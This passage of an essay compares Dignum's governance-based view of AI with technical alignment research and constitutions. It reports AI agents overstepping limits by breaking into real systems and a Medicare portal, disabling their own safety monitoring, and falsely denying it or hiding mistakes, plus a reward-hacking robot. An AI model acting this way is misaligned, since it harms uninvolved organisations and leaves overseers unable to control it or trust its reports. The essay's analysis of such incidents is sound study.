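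About half of the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang and colleagues report that the two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and that the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. The exercise had little lasting effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

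OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a broader exercise, which compared people's views with the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. They did not read the Spec. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies by the Spec's rules. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed with them most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

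OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which the company reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed some, and rejected others on grounds of principle or practicality. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. The participants never saw the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have supported the changes.

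Dignum's warning about crowds applies to both exercises, and OpenAI concedes much of it. Participants judged single replies without weighing one principle against another, so they might approve of erotica for adults, for example, without thinking about how to protect children. Both companies also concentrated on views that most participants shared, which is a sensible way to find common ground but avoids cases where some people's views must be overruled.

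### Who writes the companies' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic now each publish a long statement of the values they want their models to follow. OpenAI's current Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says it writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. A hospital can therefore adapt a model to its own work, but only OpenAI can change the Spec.

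Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. The philosopher Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and other Anthropic staff contributed. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes an 84-page document, written mainly for Claude, that explains the reasons for the values Anthropic wants Claude to adopt. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its copyright in the document. Anyone may copy and rewrite the text, but Anthropic decides which version it uses.

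Neither company gives outsiders a vote on amendments. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) expresses a wish for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". In the 2025 exercise, the public helped by commenting, and OpenAI made the choices. Lawfare left open whether people who examine Anthropic's constitution will have real authority to amend it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make the document hard to change, but notes that it does not address who is in charge of changing it. The name "constitution" can mislead, because a national constitution normally limits the people in power and stops them from rewriting it alone.

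By Dignum's standards, these documents improve on unwritten values. Anyone can read them, quote them to the company and point out where a model departs from them. They do less well on participation, because each company chooses whom to consult and what to adopt. They may also be getting harder to check. Azar describes Anthropic's constitution as a move from rigid rules towards principles, and OpenAI's October update dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. There are good reasons for this. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. But an auditor can test a 30% limit on repayments much more easily than a requirement to show care.

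### Settling disputes

Dignum's methods do not resolve disagreements that remain after the bank, its applicants and the regulator have all given their views. *Responsible Autonomy* has a section called "Who sets the values?" but gives no rule for choosing between conflicting values. *Governance by Glass-Box* treats the law as a minimum and leaves the choice of further norms open to debate. It suggests that a customer who dislikes one bank's privacy rules might find another bank, but people usually cannot choose a different tax office.

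The omission matters even for a well-documented system. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) proposes a different "Glassbox", in which a language model's answers pass through an explicit map, drawn by experts, of how factors affect one another. The paper asks who draws the map, under what authority, and how the experts resolve their disagreements. It warns that institutions may trust such a system more because its records are orderly, which makes a bad initial choice more harmful.

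Dignum's recent writing suggests using democratic politics to settle whose values an AI system should reflect. In the January post, Dignum calls decisions about fairness moral and political. In *On Magnifica Humanitas*, Dignum faults the encyclical for not asking whether certain AI systems should exist at all, and "with what democratic mandate". Dignum therefore seems to want elected institutions to have the final say when stakeholders cannot agree, at least on serious matters.

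That would settle the loan case within one country, where a parliament could choose a rule and a court could enforce it. It is harder to apply to a chatbot used in more than a hundred countries, whose parliaments would choose differently. Dignum also doubts that most governments can currently do this. She writes that they lack the technical capacity, the resources and above all the political will to challenge large technology companies. A democratic parliament can also pass a bad law, as the Dutch parliament did with childcare benefits. Families affected by such a law need someone who can overrule a decision even when it followed proper procedures, and Dignum's method does not identify who that should be.

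## How Dignum's approach differs from technical alignment research

Dignum and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, both use the story of King Midas to explain why it is hard to get an AI system to behave as people intend. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, then found that this included his food. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell concludes that engineers should stop giving machines fixed goals and instead build machines that are unsure what people want and learn it from them. In the September 2026 post on Thinking in Public, Dignum blames the people who set a goal without limiting how a system may reach it.

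### Russell's uncertain machines

Russell proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. Such a machine starts out unsure what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. In Russell's example, a robot called Robbie could book a hotel for a woman called Harriet. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60, so the average is +10.

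If Robbie books at once, the expected value is 10, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. Robbie can also propose the booking and give Harriet the chance to switch Robbie off. She will do so in the 40% of cases where the booking would be bad for her. In the other 60%, she will let the booking go ahead, and it will be worth 30 on average. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30, or 18.

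In general, if *U* is the plan's value to Harriet and E means the average over all possibilities, acting at once is worth E[*U*] and asking is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less. Asking helps because Harriet knows something that Robbie does not. Robbie then has a reason to let her stop it, even if nobody has written a rule requiring it to.

That reason disappears once the machine is sure Harriet would agree. If the booking were worth between 5 and 15, the average would still be 10, but Harriet would never refuse, so asking would gain nothing and could cause a delay. A machine that was wrongly sure of her agreement would also go ahead without asking. Harriet must also be able to judge the proposal, which is easy for a hotel booking and much harder for a plan with thousands of steps.

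### Training from human feedback

AI companies have mostly used a simpler method to learn what people want, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI describe a standard version in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. They began with a model that could only continue a text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers trained the model to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's replies to the same request.

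The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score. If replies A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). If A scores one point higher than B, this probability is about 73%. The researchers then adjusted the language model to get higher scores, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour. People preferred the resulting model's replies to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

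This is only part of what Russell wants. The system learns from people's choices, but the last step treats the learned score as the goal, leaving no uncertainty that would lead the model to seek more human input. Behavior can also score highly without being what people wanted. In *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), OpenAI describes a simulated robot that people trained to grasp objects by judging videos of its attempts. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

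### Agents with explicit goals and limits

Dignum's alternative comes from research on multi-agent systems. In *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), she and Frank Dignum, her husband and a fellow computer scientist at Umeå, object that an agent built on a language model may do a task well once and badly the next time. Asked to book flights for a conference, it might choose flights that fit the first and last sessions. The next time, it might book the return for the morning of the last day because that ticket was on sale. A more careful instruction would prevent this particular mistake, but only if the user thought to give it.

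Dignum and Dignum would begin with an older kind of agent, in which programmers represent beliefs, goals and intentions separately. For the conference, the agent's beliefs would include the dates and the available flights. Its goal would be to have the traveller there for every session, and its intention would be the plan it had committed to. Norms would constrain that plan, and the agent's role would limit whose orders it followed and on what subjects. A language model would fill in specific parts, such as the practical steps of booking, and the agent would check the result against the goal and reject, for example, a return flight on the last morning.

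An agent with explicit goals can also recognize when to give up. If it is looking for a flight from Amsterdam to Paris, it can search every route within a set geographical corridor and, if none is suitable, go back to the user rather than book one through Rome. Dignum and Dignum think a bad action is often worse than no action, because other agents may build on it before anyone notices, and somebody then has to work out which steps to undo.

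The older systems also distinguish between kinds of request. Suppose someone wants to avoid a visitor and has a personal agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should answer if it already has the information, but it should not contact the visitor to get it and reveal who asked. Programmers can give requests to share information and requests to obtain it different formal types, but the two may look the same in ordinary language.

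This approach has the same weakness that led researchers to language models. Dignum and Dignum admit that people had to add all the knowledge in traditional agents by hand, so those agents could fail in situations nobody had prepared them for. Norms make this harder, because a good agent must also recognise exceptions. For example, Dignum and Dignum say everyone accepts that a man may speed when his partner is about to give birth. Recognising that exception takes more judgment than following the rule in Dignum's September post, that a car capable of 300 km/h must not exceed 30 outside a school. Dignum and Dignum argue from examples and do not test a combined system, so they do not measure how much ability such an agent would lose in exchange for being easier to check.

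### Where the two approaches differ

| | Technical alignment research | Dignum's approach |
|---|---|---|
| What people change | The model's behaviour, through examples, rankings and scores | The goals, norms, roles and permissions around the model |
| What counts as success | Good behaviour, including in situations unlike the training | Actions that people can check against stated goals and norms |
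| Who answers for failure | Usually left to law and company policy | Those who set the goals, granted the permissions and chose to deploy |

Dignum and Russell differ more in their methods than in their aims. Dignum called in 2017 for systems "closely aligned with human values", and Russell would probably accept a robot that stops and asks when no flight fits. They disagree mainly about whether people can state the limits well enough in advance. Midas would have had to exempt his food, his family and everything else he might touch but not want turned to gold. Russell thinks nobody can complete such a list, so the machine should treat its instructions as incomplete evidence of what people want. Dignum writes that researchers on autonomous agents have understood and addressed this failure for thirty years.

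They have addressed it for agents with narrow tasks. An agent that spends a day writing software makes thousands of choices that nobody could list beforehand, and Dignum and Dignum concede that traditional agents also go wrong when a user forgets something. However, limits on access are easier to state than good behaviour. A company can decide which computers an agent may reach even if it can't define good software.

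### Do agents act only with powers people gave them?

In the September post, Dignum argues that agents that seem to slip out of control can do only what people have made possible, because people supply the computing power, energy, money and access rights. "Agents do not escape", Dignum writes, calling it a failure of governance to give them broad permissions without oversight. Dignum also argues that reports of models scheming or resisting shutdown come from constructed tests that prompt the behaviour, and show "a pattern in text, not a decision".

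Three days earlier, Anthropic had published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), on four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Much of it supports Dignum's first claim. One outside partner had built all four tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the setup and left them connected. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that one model reached a production database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

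The connection explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they continued despite signs that the systems were real. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It also mentioned a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had connected the model deliberately, so a configuration mistake cannot explain its actions.

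These were all constructed tests, as Dignum's second claim would predict. The testers had asked the models to hack, but not to attack uninvolved companies. Whether the output was "a pattern in text" also mattered little to those companies, since the text included commands that ran on their computers.

OpenAI's cases fit the second claim less well. On 16 September, four days after Dignum's post, the company published six reports of misbehaviour during training or evaluation. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* lists attempts to hide mistakes, made-up data and actions without permission. Training is the ordinary process of making a model and isn't meant to provoke bad behaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) covers two further cases that OpenAI described that month, in which agents treated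 routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

The best-known case is an OpenAI agent's breach, in June 2026, of an Australian portal for data on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The economist John Quiggin agrees with Dignum. In *We don't need to panic about AI* (2026), he compares the breach to failures of Australia's emergency phone line, for which people blamed the telephone companies and not their computers. Quiggin recalls that "the computer made a mistake"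 was a routine excuse in the 1960s, until people learned to look for the wrong data or the badly written program.

Quiggin describes the agent's instruction as something like "find Australian medicine statistics". If so, nobody asked it to break in. The instruction left open how far the agent could go, much like the question about the visitor's arrival. An explicit norm against entering private systems might have stopped it. But the comparison with the 1960s is imperfect because nobody wrote a line telling this agent to enter the portal, so programmers can't find and correct a faulty line as they could in an old program.

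The case also exposes an ambiguity in Dignum's first claim between making an act possible and authorising it. OpenAI made the breach possible by giving an agent computers and an internet connection, but the Australian government never gave the agent permission to enter. Similarly, a courier firm that lends an employee a van makes it possible for him to burgle a house along the way, and may have to answer for hiring him carelessly, but it did not authorise the burglary. Dignum is right that people supplied the means in all these cases, and that is a good reason to hold them responsible, but it does not show that the agents stayed within the limits people had set.

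Late disclosure supports Dignum's view much more clearly, because it was entirely people's doing. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of its October cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Anthropic started reviewing its own tests only two days after OpenAI's first disclosure in July. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some that also had internet access. Preparing material for METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, led staff to find those in August, including the fourth incident, which dated from January. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

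### Teaching a model why

Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) at Anthropic found that training a model differently can greatly change how much it misbehaves, so missing limits and careless permissions are not the only causes of misbehaviour. For *Teaching Claude Why*, they trained older Claude models in several ways and compared how the models then behaved. One model learned to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. Although this training was in giving advice, the model's own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas.

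Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not. A company that looked only at the test score could have believed the problem was solved.

The test did not give the better-trained models fewer permissions, so the improvement must have come from the training. This is a problem for any view that attributes misbehaviour to governance alone. The evidence is limited because it comes from older models and Anthropic was studying its own products. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was much less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts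 to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. While that remains true, companies also need limits that hold when the training fails, as Dignum recommends.

### Accountability without reliability

Naming a responsible party can change whether and how a company uses a model, even though it doesn't teach anyone how to make the model reliable. Suppose an agent earns a company €10 per task, and one task in 10,000 causes €50,000 of damage to someone else. The expected damage is €5 per task, so a company that had to pay for it would still run the agent and compensate the victims. If each accident caused €200,000 of damage, the expected damage would be €20 per task, and the company would restrict the agent or withdraw it. A company that never had to pay would run the agent in both cases.

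Dignum takes a similar view of systems that nobody can fully explain. In *专访｜AI伦理学者* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), Dignum said that responsibility lies with those who deploy such systems, because they know they cannot show how the systems work and use them anyway. On this view, unreliability makes the decision to deploy harder to defend. Dignum also said that unreliability makes alternatives to today's methods more important, and compared AI to a toolbox that should hold more than a single, ever-larger screwdriver.

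The software executive Mathias Biilmann expects accountability by itself to slow AI development. In *Natural pacing through human accountability* (2026), he argues that if his staff attacked other companies, even by accident, he would expect serious legal consequences and could not blame the firm's servers. He thinks it unlikely that AI would go from causing no trouble to exterminating humanity without smaller accidents in between. His argument depends on those accidents happening and on somebody noticing them in time, because companies need to have them, and pay for them, to learn what their systems can do.

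After human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate or to hold anyone to account. Dignum dismisses the published probabilities of extinction as personal beliefs, because forecasters have no model of the process, no comparable events and no data to calibrate against. That is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but it does not show that the risk is small. If the risk is real, people have to exercise responsibility beforehand by refusing to give AI systems some permissions at all. Dignum gives the example of nuclear weapons, where an AI system could contribute to a launch only if a state had removed humans from the decision.

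Reliable training also falls short without accountability. A perfectly obedient agent at the Dutch tax office would have applied the "all or nothing" policy exactly as written. An agent trained to object might have protected some families, but only if officials had to listen to the objection. Outsiders also need a way to check a company's claim that its model is reliable and the power to act if the claim is false. METR can review Anthropic's records because Anthropic agreed to it, which is weaker than accountability to a body that can impose consequences.

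### Dignum's reply to "Pacing the Frontier"

The disagreement has also reached policy. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work.

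Dignum replied on 31 July in *Thinking in Public* with a post called *Pacing is not direction*. The title distinguishes how fast companies develop AI from what they develop it for. The September post uses the example of a speed limit outside a school to make a related point, that society can direct how people use a technology without stopping its progress. Dignum's "question zero" would come before any decision about speed.

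The signatories could fairly answer that the two go together, because they want the extra time partly to strengthen oversight. That time would also help researchers find out why training so often fails to carry over to new situations. But the statement does not specify who should choose the direction or who should pay when a system causes harm. If governments slowed every company equally and changed nothing else, the same executives would still decide what to build.
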